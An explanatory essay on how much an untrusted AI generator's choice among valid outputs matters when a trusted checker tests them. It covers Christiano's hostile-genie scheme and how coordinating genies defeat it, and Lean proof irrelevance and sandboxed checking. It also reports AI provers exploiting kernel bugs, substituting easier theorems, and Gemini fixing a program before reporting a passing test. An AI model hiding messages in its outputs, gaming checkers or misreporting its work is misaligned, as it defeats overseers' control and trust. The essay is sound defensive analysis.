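# How much an untrusted generator's leftover choices matter in proofs, programs and physical designs

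## What a check settles and what it leaves to the generator

Checking an answer is often far easier than finding it. A person who could never have proved a theorem can still run a finished proof through a program that checks every step. Many proposals for getting useful work out of an AI whose aims nobody can vouch for rely on this difference. The AI produces outputs, a trusted check tests each one, and people use only those that pass.

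The *generator* is whatever produces the output, here an untrusted AI. The *specification* is the stated condition on the output, and the *checker* is the trusted procedure that accepts or rejects it. The *valid set* contains every output that actually meets the specification, including those nobody has found yet. The *use* is what someone does after an output is accepted, which may be to record the verdict and discard the output, or to read, run or build it.

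AI developers already work roughly like this. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (Kang and Kim, 2026) describes current AI systems for coding and mathematics as a loop in which a statistical model proposes candidates, a deductive component checks each one, and the loop keeps those that pass. Its example from mathematics is the more than seven hundred manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026, many with versions in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, Philipp (2026) had AI agents write all the code and proofs of a verification system. Humans review the specifications but not the code or proofs, and a manifest lists what a user must still take on trust.

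Kang and Kim argue that the checker's acceptance is correct however the model produced the candidate, so the model contributes only the order in which candidates arrive. "Only" understates this contribution. The loop stops at the first candidate that passes, so whoever sets the order also decides which valid candidate is returned. That freedom is the *leftover choice*, and how much it matters depends on what a hostile generator could do with it.

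### Three failures that are easy to confuse

A checked output can fail the person relying on it because the checker passed something that does not meet the specification, which is called *false acceptance*. This happened in Lean in July 2026. Lean's *kernel* is the small core program that does the final checking, and *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) explains that a proof that passes is only as trustworthy as the kernel. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about whole numbers. In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, skybrian quotes a postmortem that traces the "disproof" to a kernel bug. According to Lean's release note (2026), a malicious program could use that bug to get a proof of False accepted, and every statement follows from False. A separately written checker did not share the bug, but Kumar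 showed that a single proof could exploit both the kernel's bug and an unrelated one in the other checker.

The object someone checks can also differ from the one they use. *SWE-Proof* (2026), which tests whether language models can fix real software issues with machine-checked proofs, verifies one implementation and then runs a separate patch. The evidence that the two match comes from execution, fuzzing (feeding in large numbers of generated inputs) and adversarial audit, not from a proof.

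In November 2025 Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, produced a valid Lean proof of Erdős problem 124. But Erdős had posed two versions of the problem. Thomas Bloom, who collects Erdős's problems on a website, pointed out in Zulip Chat Archive's *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025) that Aristotle had solved the easier one, and that its proof did not appear to address the harder version in the original paper. He also wondered whether Erdős had miswritten the easier version. For anyone who cared about the harder version, the specification described the wrong problem, and checking the proof could not have revealed this. Philipp's system locks each specification after review so that the AI agents cannot weaken it, but he notes that "a wrong specification can be frozen".

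Leftover choice is what remains when the checker is sound and the specification does ask for something its author wants, but more than one output meets it. Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026), in *DafnyCert*, measured how common this is in Dafny, a programming language in which the programmer writes down conditions and an automatic prover tests the code against them. For a specification $S$ and an input $x$ they define

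$$A_S(x) = \{\, y : y \text{ satisfies the stated condition for } x \,\},$$

the set of answers that the specification admits. The specification is strong if there is exactly one such answer for every permitted input, and weak if some input has more than one. Of 3,910 verified methods (a method is a small unit of program), 3,323 had weak specifications, or 85%. The methods come from two benchmark collections, so the share need not carry over to code that engineers have specified with care.

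One weak specification is for a program that computes how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too high. It requires only that the answer be zero or more. For a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and steps of at most 1, the original program returns 462, but a program that always returns 0 also passes verification.

The ladder case is borderline, because "zero or more" is arguably just a wrong aim. It differs from the Erdős case in that the valid outputs included the right answer, 462. A well-meaning generator would have returned it, and nobody would have noticed the gap in the specification. In the Erdős case, every valid proof of the easy problem is a proof of the easy problem, whatever the generator's intentions. A decent test for leftover choice is therefore to hold the checker and the specification fixed, swap in a friendly generator, and see whether the trouble goes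 away while every output stays valid.

Silva and colleagues measure a specification's strength by counting the answers it allows for a given input. But when an AI writes the program, its output is the program itself, and a specification that is strong in their sense can still allow a great many programs that all give the same answers.

### The genie in the bottle

The clearest statement of the problem predates all of these systems. It is a thought experiment called *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, which Paul Christiano, later a prominent AI alignment researcher, posted to the forum LessWrong in December 2010 (paulfchristiano, 2010). A genie more intelligent than all human scientists and engineers combined hates humanity and wants to destroy civilization. It is confined to a bottle and can act on the world only by sending messages through a filter that the bottle's owner controls.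 The owner can destroy the genie for good or release it into another world, from which it can never affect this one, and the genie cares about being released more than anything else. The owner can also get new genies on demand.

The natural tasks for such a genie are those where a machine can test the answer, such as proving the Riemann hypothesis or finding a physical theory that accounts for unexplained data. Christiano rejects the obvious plan of letting through any message that solves the problem, then freeing the genie if it succeeds and destroying it if it fails. A valid proof could also encode a threat that manipulates its reader into giving the genie more power, and a program that correctly predicts the motion of galaxies could also be a destructive AI. The check would be right to accept both, because each solves the problem that was set.

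So he limits the filter's output to a single bit. The genie gives its proof to the filter, which checks it and reports to the owner only whether the genie succeeded. The genie could leak extra information through the timing of the report, so the filter accepts messages for a fixed period, say ten minutes, and always reports at the end of it. A person can think through everything a genie might do with one bit. But the owner never sees the proof they wanted.

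Christiano recovers the proof with a standard trick from complexity theory. The owner asks one genie for a proof of length 1, releases or destroys it, then asks another for a proof of length 2, and continues until a genie succeeds, perhaps at length ten million. The owner then fixes that length and asks for a proof that begins with 0. If no genie provides one, the owner takes the first symbol to be 1, asks for a proof that begins with 10, and continues symbol by symbol. The result is the shortest proof that the genies could find, and the first in dictionary order among those of that length. A genie can't falsely claim to have a proof, because the filter checks it. It can lie only by withholding a proof that it has, and it is destroyed if it does.

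If this procedure works, the genies do all the mathematics without influencing which solution comes out. Christiano wrote that their influence was exactly zero in a strong sense, though one that is hard to formalize. This is partly because the procedure finds the shortest proof the genies can find, which may not be the shortest that exists. When a commenter suggested also requiring a proof of minimality, Christiano replied that he was assuming a very smart genie, not an omniscient one, so it might be unable to find such a proof.

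Some commenters thought he wanted extra assurance that the proof was correct. Another commenter, jimrandomh, corrected them by explaining that the proof checker already ensures correctness, and that the thing to prevent is correct information that "has all of its degrees of freedom besides correctness optimized against you".

### Why the scheme fails

Christiano later added two notes to the post. In one, he concedes that he could not prove that a rational genie would behave as he had assumed. In the other, he says that the scheme "doesn't work at all".

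The commenters' reason was that the genies may coordinate. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that genies in separate bottles could each work out that the others are in the same position and settle on a joint plan, without communicating or sharing a goal. Another commenter, jsteinhardt, suggested they might hold out for the first proof in dictionary order that contains some pernicious message. Every genie with a shorter proof that lacks the message then answers "no" and goes into the fire, and the search ends at the proof that contains it. Vladimir_Nesov recommended treating all the genies as making a single decision. On that view, asking many tiny questions achieves nothing, since the same mind still chooses the same proof.

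jimrandomh defended the argument as far as its assumptions went. If each genie truly puts its own release above everything else, the others have nothing to offer that would make up for dying, and every one of them prefers all-round honesty to all-round sacrifice. What he doubted was that any real AI would have such tidy preferences. A genie that expects its successors to take over the universe may also expect them to undo its punishment. At the time Christiano took much the same line as jimrandomh on the incentives.

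In April 2012 Wei Dai pointed Christiano to *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty*, a puzzle in which one agent wants only paperclips and another wants only staples. A digit of pi that neither has yet computed decides which of them will control the universe. The winner will be able to make $10^{20}$ of the other agent's product but only $10^{10}$ of its own, so before either knows the digit, both would agree that the winner should hand control to the loser. The puzzle is whether the winner should honour the deal once it has computed the digit. Dai suggested that a genie might likewise commit to cooperating before it has found a proof, when it cannot yet tell whether it will be among the winners or the losers. Christiano replied that the scheme does not work and that his original problem was not specified precisely enough.

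The objection removed the reason for confidence that each genie would act alone, and the scheme had no other support. I don't think the objection shows that the genies would succeed, though. Nesov changed his mind repeatedly about the paperclip puzzle and finished by writing that he no longer knew the correct decision. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) is more formal work in the same spirit, and it models agents with different values and no causal contact that still gain by cooperating.

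### Generic harm and selection harm

The post's account of the problem still holds even though its proposed solution fails. Christiano remarks that even a perfect extraction would leave one danger in place, because a *generic* solution might itself be a disaster. Perhaps almost every cure for cancer also wipes out humanity. An innocent pick from the valid set would then almost certainly kill everyone, even if the genie had no say in it.

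That remark splits the harm from a valid output into a part that comes with the task and a part that comes from the chooser. The name *selection harm* for the chooser's part, and the definition that follows, are new here and come from none of the works cited. Let $V$ be the valid set, let $h_u(y)$ be the harm that output $y$ does under use $u$, and let $q$ describe how a generator would pick from $V$ if it paid no regard to harm. Then

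$$\text{selection harm} = \max_{y \in V} h_u(y) - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\,[h_u(y)],$$

the harm from the worst valid output minus the harm to expect from an indifferent pick. It is a worst case. A real generator may be unable to find the worst output, or may have no interest in it.

Suppose there are a thousand valid cures, and score extinction as 1 and no harm as 0. If 999 of them would cause extinction and one is harmless, a random pick has an expected harm of 0.999 and the worst pick has a harm of 1, so the selection harm is 0.001. If only one would cause extinction, a random pick has an expected harm of 0.001 and the selection harm is 0.999. A hostile generator would cause extinction in both cases. Picking at random instead would be very unlikely to prevent extinction in the first case and very likely to prevent it in the second, so a low selection harm doesn't mean the cures are safe.

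Choosing $q$ is the awkward part of the definition, because there are many ways to be indifferent. Christiano's post contains two. The symbol-by-symbol questions are meant to produce the shortest proof, while a faster version he sketches in the comments is meant to produce a proof drawn uniformly at random. These can give different baselines, so any figure for selection harm has to come with the $q$ used to calculate it.

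### Counting the choice in bits

The size of the valid set measures how much choice the generator has, but not necessarily how dangerous that choice is. With $N$ valid outputs, the generator has $\log_2 N$ bits of choice, the number needed to specify one of them. Christiano's faster version uses this quantity. It adds random constraints, each of which half of all possible proofs satisfy, so after $k$ of them about $N/2^k$ valid proofs remain. When $k$ is close to $\log_2 N$, only one or two are left, and the generator has almost no choice. Finding the right length and the right $k$ by binary search takes about 80 questions for a proof a trillion symbols long.

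The number of bits left to a generator's choice limits how much information it can send through that choice. Suppose a theorem has $2^{20}$ valid proofs, a little over a million. A generator that picks freely among them can send 20 bits to a reader who knows the code, enough to spell any four-letter word.

Now suppose the owner records that the theorem holds and deletes the proof without anyone reading it. Two valid outputs have an *inert difference* if swapping one for the other doesn't change the result of a given use. For this use, every difference among the million proofs is inert. The generator still has 20 bits of choice, but selection harm is zero because the worst proof does exactly as much harm as the average one.

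Suppose instead that a task has only two valid programs, so the generator has one bit of choice. Both programs return the right answers, but one also sends the user's secret key to a stranger. The leak does harm $L$, and the clean program does none. If an indifferent generator would pick by coin toss, the expected harm is $L/2$ and so is the selection harm. If it would write the clean program, because leaking takes extra code that the task does not call for, the selection harm is $L$. Either way, all the selection harm in the two examples comes from this one bit, and none from the 20 bits.

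## Proof irrelevance: when two proofs count as the same

Deleting a proof after checking it prevents the differences between valid proofs from affecting anything later. Lean partly achieves this while keeping the proof. Its logic includes *proof irrelevance*, the rule that any two proofs of the same proposition count as equal. Two further rules keep the details of a proof out of data and running programs.

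### Propositions as types

Programming languages sort data into types. The number 3 has the type Nat (the natural numbers), and a function that takes a number and returns text has the type Nat → String. A *term* is an expression that has a type. Compilers routinely check that every term has the type its author claims.

Proof assistants such as Lean reuse this machinery for mathematics. Theorem Proving in Lean 4's *Propositions and Proofs* explains that a proposition $p$ is a type, and a proof of $p$ is a term of that type. Checking a proof therefore means checking that a term has the right type. A proof of "$p$ implies $q$" is a function that turns any proof of $p$ into a proof of $q$. A proof of "$p$ and $q$" is a pair of proofs, and a proof of "$p$ or $q$" is a proof of either $p$ or $q$, labeled to show which one it proves.

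Some propositions have more than one proof in this sense. For example, "if $p$, then if $p$, then $p$" can be proved by the function that takes two proofs of $p$ and returns the first, or by the one that returns the second. If these functions took numbers instead of proofs, they would be different, since given 3 and 5 one would return 3 and the other 5. The designer of the logic decides whether they also count as different proofs.

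Theorem Proving in Lean 4 describes two views on this question. On the constructive view, a proposition is a type of data, and its proofs are mathematical objects in their own right. The other view treats propositions as types only as a coding trick, in which a false proposition is an empty type and a true one is a type with a single element, the fact that it is true. Lean's rule fits the second view. The two functions above are equal because both can only return that single element.

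### The rules for Prop

Lean puts all propositions in a universe (a type whose members are types) called Prop. The Lean Language Reference's *Propositions* lists five properties of Prop, three of which concern the choice of proof: definitional proof irrelevance, restricted elimination and run-time irrelevance.

Two things are *definitionally* equal if Lean accepts them as equal without a proof, as it does with $2+2$ and 4. They are *propositionally* equal if someone can prove them equal, and a user may then have to cite that proof each time they swap one for the other. Lean makes any two proofs of the same proposition definitionally equal. So if $h$ and $h'$ both prove $p$, whatever holds of $h$ inside the logic also holds of $h'$, and a function that takes a proof of $p$ as input gives equal results for both.

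Proof irrelevance applies to anything in Prop, even if it looks like data. *Notes on Lean* declares a copy of the natural numbers, with a zero and a successor for each number, as a proposition. Lean then accepts that its zero equals its one, because both are proofs of the same proposition.

Lean could not keep this rule if functions were free to open a proof and return what they found. The Lean Language Reference's *lean.propRecLargeElim*, the manual's page on an error message, shows why with the statement that some number is greater than 0. Let $h$ prove it by offering 1 as the example, or *witness*, and let $h'$ prove it by offering 2. Suppose a function getWitness could return the witness from any such proof. Because $h = h'$,

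$$1 = \text{getWitness}(h) = \text{getWitness}(h') = 2.$$

Lean therefore rejects the definition of getWitness. To *eliminate* a proof is to take it apart and use the pieces, and Lean generally allows this only if the result is another proof. This rule is called restricted elimination. It also prevents a program from finding out which half of "$p$ or $q$" somebody proved. A mathematician can still write "let $x$ be such a number" and reason about $x$, as long as the reasoning ends in a proposition.

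The exception is for *subsingletons*, types with at most one element. According to the Lean Language Reference, Lean recognizes them by their form. A proposition qualifies if it has at most one *constructor*, a basic way of building a proof, and if each of the constructor's arguments is either a proof or already fixed by the statement. "True", "False", "$p$ and $q$" and "$a = b$" all qualify. "$p$ or $q$" fails because it has two constructors. An existence statement fails because its constructor takes a witness, which is data. The test is conservative, so "$1=1$ or $1=2$" also fails, although only its first half has a proof.

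Programs use these exceptions in two ways. A proof of False lets a program dismiss a case that cannot arise, and a proof that two types are equal lets it treat a value of one as a value of the other. Neither use lets an untrusted prover influence the data, because each proposition has at most one possible proof and the prover cannot choose between alternatives.

Those two rules concern the logic, but programs that are equal in the logic can still differ in speed or size. If proofs remained in compiled code, a generator could slow a program down by supplying a long proof. Lean's compiler prevents this by erasing proofs, which is what run-time irrelevance means. Proofs take up no space in the compiled program, and Functional Programming in Lean notes that any computation inside a proof disappears with it. Where the compiled code needs a value in place of a proof, the compiler inserts a trivial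 one.

### An even number with its proof

Lean can package a piece of data with a proof about it. The Lean Language Reference's *Subtypes* gives the type of even numbers as an example:

$$\{\, n : \text{Nat} \;//\; n \bmod 2 = 0 \,\}.$$

An element of the type of even numbers is a pair of a number $n$ and a proof that $n$ leaves no remainder when divided by 2. One pair might contain 4 and a proof by direct division, while another contains 4 and a proof based on the theorem that doubling any whole number gives an even number. The numbers are the same, and the proofs are equal because they prove the same proposition, so the pairs are definitionally equal. The compiler represents each pair exactly as it would represent the number 4.

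A package that holds 6 is still different from one that holds 4. If someone asks an untrusted generator for an even number, its choice between 4 and 6 could matter a great deal, for example if the number is a dose. But its choice between two proofs that the same number is even makes no difference to any function or compiled program that receives the package.

Lean's rule isn't always needed to get this result. In the forum thread *why proof irrelevance?*, Ping J (2025) asked what would go wrong if Lean treated distinct proofs as distinct objects. Riccardo Brasca answered that two packages could then hold the same value and still be different, which a mathematician would find crazy. Florent Schaffhauser replied that this cannot happen with natural numbers. A procedure can decide whether two natural numbers are equal, so by Hedberg's theorem any two proofs of the same equality between them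 are equal. "$n \bmod 2 = 0$" is such an equality, so the two packages of 4 would be provably equal even without Lean's rule. Brasca conceded the point and switched his example to the non-negative real numbers, where no general procedure decides equality.

### Choosing a witness without seeing the proof

Lean does have a function, Classical.choose, that turns an existence proof into data. Given a proof $h$ that some $x$ has a property, it returns an $x$ with that property. It relies on the axiom of choice, which *Axioms and Computation* in Theorem Proving in Lean 4 states as a way to get an element from any non-empty type. Classical.choose seems to do the same thing as the forbidden getWitness.

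getWitness was supposed to return the number that the proof had used, whereas Classical.choose is only guaranteed to return a number with the stated property. The proofs $h$ and $h'$ above, with witnesses 1 and 2, are already equal, so Classical.choose returns the same number for both. We can prove only what follows from that number being greater than 0. It might be 1, 2 or 57, and the axioms don't determine which. A prover that offers 2 instead of 1 therefore doesn't change what Classical.choose returns.

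Theorem Proving in Lean 4 says that choice principles completely erase the distinction between the irrelevant and the data-relevant parts of the theory. They do let data come from a proof that something exists, but the data depends on the claim, not on how anyone proved it. A prover who also words the claim can therefore control the data. For example, given a proof that there is a number equal to 2, Classical.choose has to return 2.

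The function doesn't affect running programs either, because Lean can't generate code for a definition that uses choice to produce data. Lean requires the author to mark such a definition as noncomputable.

### Rocq and homotopy type theory

The proof assistant Rocq, formerly Coq, also has a universe called Prop and restricts what can come out of a proof, partly so that it can remove proofs when it extracts programs. But it doesn't make two proofs in Prop definitionally equal. According to *Definitional Proof Irrelevance Made Accessible* (Felicissimo, Leray and colleagues, 2026), Prop is compatible with the principle that any two proofs are propositionally equal, so a user can add the principle as an axiom. But the user must then insert explicit rewriting steps wherever two packages differ only in their proofs. The axiom can also block calculation, so that an expression for a number no longer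 reduces to a numeral.

Rocq therefore has a second universe, SProp, for *strict* propositions, whose proofs are all definitionally equal. The Rocq manual gives an example that wraps a strict proposition in a box belonging to ordinary Prop. Two such boxes are not definitionally equal, but a short proof can show that they are equal by opening both, because their contents are definitionally equal. The manual still lists SProp as experimental.

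SProp's exceptions are narrower than Lean's. In general, only an empty proposition such as False can be used to produce data, so a proof of equality in SProp can't convert a value from one type to another. Felicissimo and colleagues report that Rocq users use ordinary Prop when they need such a conversion.

Lean keeps the wider exceptions, which makes its equality checking incomplete. One exception covers proofs that a recursive function eventually stops. Lean can evaluate the function by unfolding such a proof one step at a time. Since all proofs of the same proposition are interchangeable, a proof that rests on a false assumption can stand in for one that spells out every step, and the evaluation may never end. Lean therefore sets an adjustable limit on the number of steps. As a result, its equality check misses some equalities that hold under its rules. It may accept $a = b$ and $b = c$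 but fail to accept $a = c$. The failure Kyle Miller describes in Ping J's thread is in the safe direction, because Lean fails to recognize two things that are equal. Still, "completely interchangeable" describes the rule more accurately than the software that implements it.

Felicissimo and colleagues propose two linked versions of the logic for Rocq, a convenient one in which checking might run forever and a stricter one in which it always ends. They prove that any proof of a strict proposition in the convenient version has a counterpart in the stricter one. They recommend not constructing the counterpart, because its details could not affect any computation. Rocq can instead record that the proposition holds, so a user can rely on a theorem of the stricter logic even if nobody has written out its proof in that logic.

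In *homotopy type theory*, which treats types rather like geometric spaces, irrelevance has to be earned one type at a time. A type $A$ is a *mere proposition* if someone can prove

$$\text{for all } x, y : A, \quad x = y.$$

Hedberg's theorem implies that any two proofs of the same equality between natural numbers are equal. Other equalities may have several different proofs, so it would be wrong to apply this rule to all of them. *Definitional Proof-Irrelevance without K* explains that building irrelevance naively into a type theory can conflict with univalence, the principle that equivalent types can be treated as equal.

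Both halves of the statement "4 is even or 4 is greater than 2" are true, so an untrusted generator can prove it from either half. In Lean the statement is a proposition, so the two proofs are equal. If "or" is instead an ordinary type with two labels, the two proofs are provably different, and the type is not a mere proposition. Later functions can then read which proof the generator chose, which is one bit of information.

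### Hidden proofs and better proofs

Proof irrelevance is different from *opacity*, which means that the system doesn't look inside a definition. Lean marks the proofs of theorems as irreducible, a hint that it generally doesn't need to unfold them. Theorem Proving in Lean 4 adds that this helps Lean check proofs in parallel, since checking one doesn't require the details of another. Proof irrelevance makes this opacity harmless, but either property can hold without the other. A proof is interchangeable with every other proof of the same proposition even when it is fully visible. Hiding a number's definition doesn't make it interchangeable with other numbers, and a program can still print its value.

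Some proofs can still be better than others under this rule. Theorem Proving in Lean 4 recommends a command that labels what a step proves, because the label can make the proof clearer and help catch errors, even though Lean ends up with the same term either way. Mathematicians also value a proof for what else it teaches them. Euclid showed that there are infinitely many primes by constructing a number that no prime on a given list divides. Euler's proof also shows that the reciprocals of the primes add up to infinity. Lean counts both as the same proof that there are infinitely many primes, so someone who wants to record Euler's extra result in the logic has to state it as a separate theorem.

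### The file that holds the proof

Lean's rule applies only inside the logic, to terms that Lean has already read, but a generator delivers a file. Two files that prove the same theorem can differ in length, checking time, comments and the names of intermediate steps. One of them might exploit a bug in the checker. Lean's #print command displays a theorem's particular proof, and anyone can open the file in a text editor. So a generator can still send a reader a message through its choice of proof, even though Lean counts all proofs of the same theorem as equal.

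## Does it matter which proof an untrusted prover picks?

A generator can't send a message through its choice of proof if nobody ever sees the proof. That suggests a short argument that the choice is harmless, with three premises:

1. Someone trusted wrote the statement to be proved, including every definition it uses, before the prover got involved.
2. The checker accepts a file only if it contains a valid proof of that statement, and checking the file has no other effect.
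3. People use only the verdict. They record that the statement holds and throw the proof away.

If all three hold, every valid proof has the same result, which is a record that the statement is true. Let $c$ be whatever harm comes from people knowing this. Then $h_u(y) = c$ for every $y$ in $V$, and

$$\text{selection harm} = c - c = 0.$$

The baseline $q$ drops out because it is constant, so its average is the same however the generator picks. The argument also doesn't need proof irrelevance. It would work even in a logic that treated every proof as distinct, because the owner discards all the proofs.

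The harm $c$ can be nonzero. For example, a theorem that a widely used cipher is easy to break could do damage no matter who proved it, but the prover's choice of proof would not add to that damage.

People already rely on something like this argument. Bernstein (2026) observes that people who trust proof-checking software enough have been happily letting language models write proofs. His example is a model's translation of textbook proofs into HOL Light, a proof checker that has survived unusually intense audits. Anyone can read those proofs in a public repository, though, so only the first two premises could apply.

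### A box that returns one bit

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* meets all three premises. (Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, or ZF, is a standard set of axioms for mathematics.) He develops the design through a dialogue in which Alice tries to make a question-answering AI safe and Bob finds flaws in each attempt. Alice seals the AI in a chamber on the Moon with a single radio link, and Bob worries that it could manipulate whoever receives the answers. She then limits the answers to a few bits and proposes asking which of two policies is better. Bob replies that a hostile AI could steer the future even through that answer.

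Alice's last design is an oracle that outputs only proofs of theorems that people chose in advance. The proofs go to a verifier, which outputs 0 or 1 before thermite destroys it. Bob accepts that this might work. The oracle can produce a 1 only if the theorem has a proof. The policy adviser can also return a single bit, but nobody can check that bit.

Bob complains that the oracle is now nearly useless. Alice could ask whether ZF proves the Riemann hypothesis, but he doesn't see how the answer would save the world. In his own field, the mathematics of AI alignment, researchers almost never know exactly which theorem they want, and most of the work is coming up with theorems. He guesses that if researchers had always had this oracle, some areas of mathematics would be decades ahead, but his own only a week or a month.

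Alice suggests that the AI could also propose theorems, perhaps by outlining a framework for building AI and proving something about it. Bob fears the framework would contain a hidden trick. Even if the proof is flawless, an AI that picks the theorem can convey a lot of information through its output and has many ways to influence later AI designs.

"Useless" is too strong outside Bob's setting. Bob wants a result that changes humanity's prospects, but many people have more modest questions that they can already state. A slide deck from Lean (2026) includes a theorem that compressing data and then decompressing it returns the original data. Anyone who already has a compression program would benefit from trustworthy confirmation that this is true of their program.

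The oracle also leaves the AI free to submit no proof. A 1 means the theorem is proved, but a 0 means only that no proof arrived. An AI that withholds some proofs can influence which projects its owner pursues, much as Christiano's genies could by answering "no". *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) describes a system that backs each "true" or "false" label on a fixed statement with a checked proof of the statement or its negation. A "false" label is then as well supported as a "true" one, though a prover could still choose which statements to leave unlabeled.

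### Who decides what the theorem says

A prover can change the theorem without saying so. Jones (2026), in *Bugs in LLM generated proofs*, warns of a "particularly insidious" bug in which a language model replaces a problem with an easier one without proving that the two are the same. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* gives an example from software testing. An early version of Gemini, Google's language model, was asked to write a test for a deliberately faulty sorting program. Gemini corrected the program, ran the test on the corrected version, and reported that the test passed.

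Some problems allow the substitution because they let the prover fill in the answer. Suppose the task is to find all whole numbers $n$ with $n^2 = 4n - 3$ and prove the answer correct. The expected answer is $\{1, 3\}$, but the prover could write "the set of whole numbers $n$ with $n^2 = 4n - 3$", which is trivial to prove correct. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) reports that AI systems learn this kind of shortcut when training rewards them for accepted proofs. Its remedy is to give the prover a list of candidate answers. The prover may propose a new one only if the candidates are all integers or decimals and the new answer has the same type, because a number can't restate the question.

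Proof irrelevance doesn't help here because the answer is data, and definitions are data too. Suppose the owner asks for a proof that a program is safe and lets the prover define "safe". The prover can define every program as safe and finish the proof in one line. In Lean, a definition of "safe" is a function from programs to propositions, and two such functions can differ even though they have the same type. Lean treats all proofs that a program is safe as equal only once the meaning of "safe" is fixed. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* recommends treating formalized definitions as suspiciously as mathematicians would treat a new axiom.

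The owner doesn't need to review every definition in a long proof, only those that the theorem's statement uses, directly or through other definitions. A definition that appears only inside the proof can't change what the theorem says.

Reading the statement in the prover's own file isn't enough, because Lean allows a file to change its own syntax, so the same text can mean something different there. The owner should write the statement in a separate file and use *comparator*, a tool that checks the submitted proof against it. According to the instructions reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, a theorem that passes proves the same statement as the owner's file, uses only axioms the owner permits, and is accepted by Lean's kernel. The owner must not have compiled the prover's file beforehand, since doing so could have let it tamper with the owner's file. A downloaded copy of Lean's mathematics library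 could also be a problem, according to Lean, if someone has altered its definitions.

One commenter on *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* writes the main theorem statements with as little AI assistance as possible, so that only "(hopefully random) mistakes" affect them. This keeps a hostile prover from choosing the errors, though the statements may still be wrong.

### A proof is also an input to the checker

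The idea that a proof's origin doesn't matter is much older than language models. Paulson's *Computational Logic* (2017) describes the LCF approach, pioneered by the computer scientist Robin Milner, which lets users write code that helps construct proofs without compromising their correctness. In such systems, only a small kernel can create a theorem, so bad user code fails to produce one.

That means a lot depends on the kernel being correct, because a prover that may submit any proof may also submit any input to the checker. Suppose a checker wrongly accepts one in a trillion of the files that people might plausibly send it. Honest users would probably never encounter such a file, but a hostile prover would search for one. Years of trouble-free use by mathematicians are therefore weak evidence of how the checker would hold up against an adversary.

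Strictly speaking, an error like this is false acceptance rather than selection harm. In a sound logic a false statement has no valid proofs, so $V$ is empty and the prover has nothing to select from. If the statement is true, the verdict is right even when the proof is bogus. The argument about valid proofs still holds, but it depends on a checker, and the prover can use its supposedly harmless freedom to attack that checker.

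A valid proof can also do harm while the checker processes it. Lean proofs often use *tactics*, programs that construct parts of a proof automatically, and a file can define new ones. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns that such code can perform arbitrary actions when it runs. Two files might contain equally valid proofs of the same theorem, but one might also delete the owner's documents during the check. This counts as selection harm, and discarding the proof afterwards doesn't prevent it.

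Lean's guidance treats unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious and describes a series of increasingly strict checks. In everyday use, two blue check marks beside a theorem show that Lean has accepted it. A command that prints the axioms the theorem depends on then reveals unfinished steps and extra assumptions elsewhere in the project. The lean4checker tool rechecks the stored proofs with Lean's kernel, which catches some attempts to add a theorem without checking it.

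Comparator is the strictest. It builds the untrusted file inside a sandbox, which limits what the file's code can reach, and exports the finished proof as plain data. It then runs the kernel on that data outside the sandbox. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* describes the exported file as a "narrow, inert channel", because it contains no code for Lean to execute. The owner must still trust the sandbox, comparator itself, the kernel, Lean's logic and the statement in the trusted file.

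### The bugs of 2026

AI provers have exploited Lean bugs without being told to. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model that writes Lean proofs, exploited a faulty tactic that let invalid proofs compile. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) finds that at least three of the DeepSeek provers' claimed solutions to benchmark problems relied on this bug. This could happen without any hostile aim, because a system that learns from accepted proofs tends to learn whatever gets them accepted.

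In the summer of 2026, people used AI to find flaws in the kernel itself. Patrick Hulin found one with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and Lean's developers released a fix on 22 July. According to *Lean 4.32.1* (The Lean Language Reference, 2026), an attacker could exploit the flaw only by running a malicious program in the same process as the kernel. Comparator prevents this, and such a program would have had more direct ways to cheat.

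Ramana Kumar's "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture was more serious. Three days after it appeared, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False. The developers pushed a fix an hour after his report, according to the postmortem quoted by skybrian. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), the note for the release with that fix, confirms that the bug could make comparator accept a false theorem.

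More fixes followed in August. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists five soundness bugs and a possible sixth. Two of the five, including the Collatz bug, could affect comparator users who relied on Lean's kernel alone. Eleven days later the developers fixed several more, some of which Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had demonstrated using the company's internal models. One of these, described in the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026), got around the ban on taking data out of a proof. This made it possible to prove False, much as getWitness would make it possible to prove $1 = 2$.

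Lean isn't unusual in having such bugs. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* counted 74 closed and 9 open reports under the label for proofs of False in Agda, another proof assistant. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* notes, in response to the Collatz affair, that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other systems too. The run of bugs found in Lean may partly reflect how many people and capable models were looking for them.

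These bugs also don't mean that an AI has fooled its owner about an important theorem. A comment on *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* says that Kumar used the Collatz file "cheekily" to promote his company, which uses a formally verified checker that he co-wrote. Anyone who reviewed the file, including Anthropic's model Claude, could see the cheat. The affair showed that a prover can get a false theorem past the recommended check, at least when everybody will want to look into the theorem.

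An owner can also weaken the checker by trusting more software than necessary. Lean lets a proof rely on the result of running compiled code, which is faster than calculating in the kernel. The security company Trail of Bits found a text-handling function whose compiled version disagreed with its logical definition. Its *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* uses this mismatch to derive a contradiction, and from that a very short "proof" of the theorem that still received blue check marks. The kernel wasn't at fault, and printing the axioms revealed the extra assumption. An owner who allowed only Lean's three standard axioms would have rejected the file.

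### Adding a second checker

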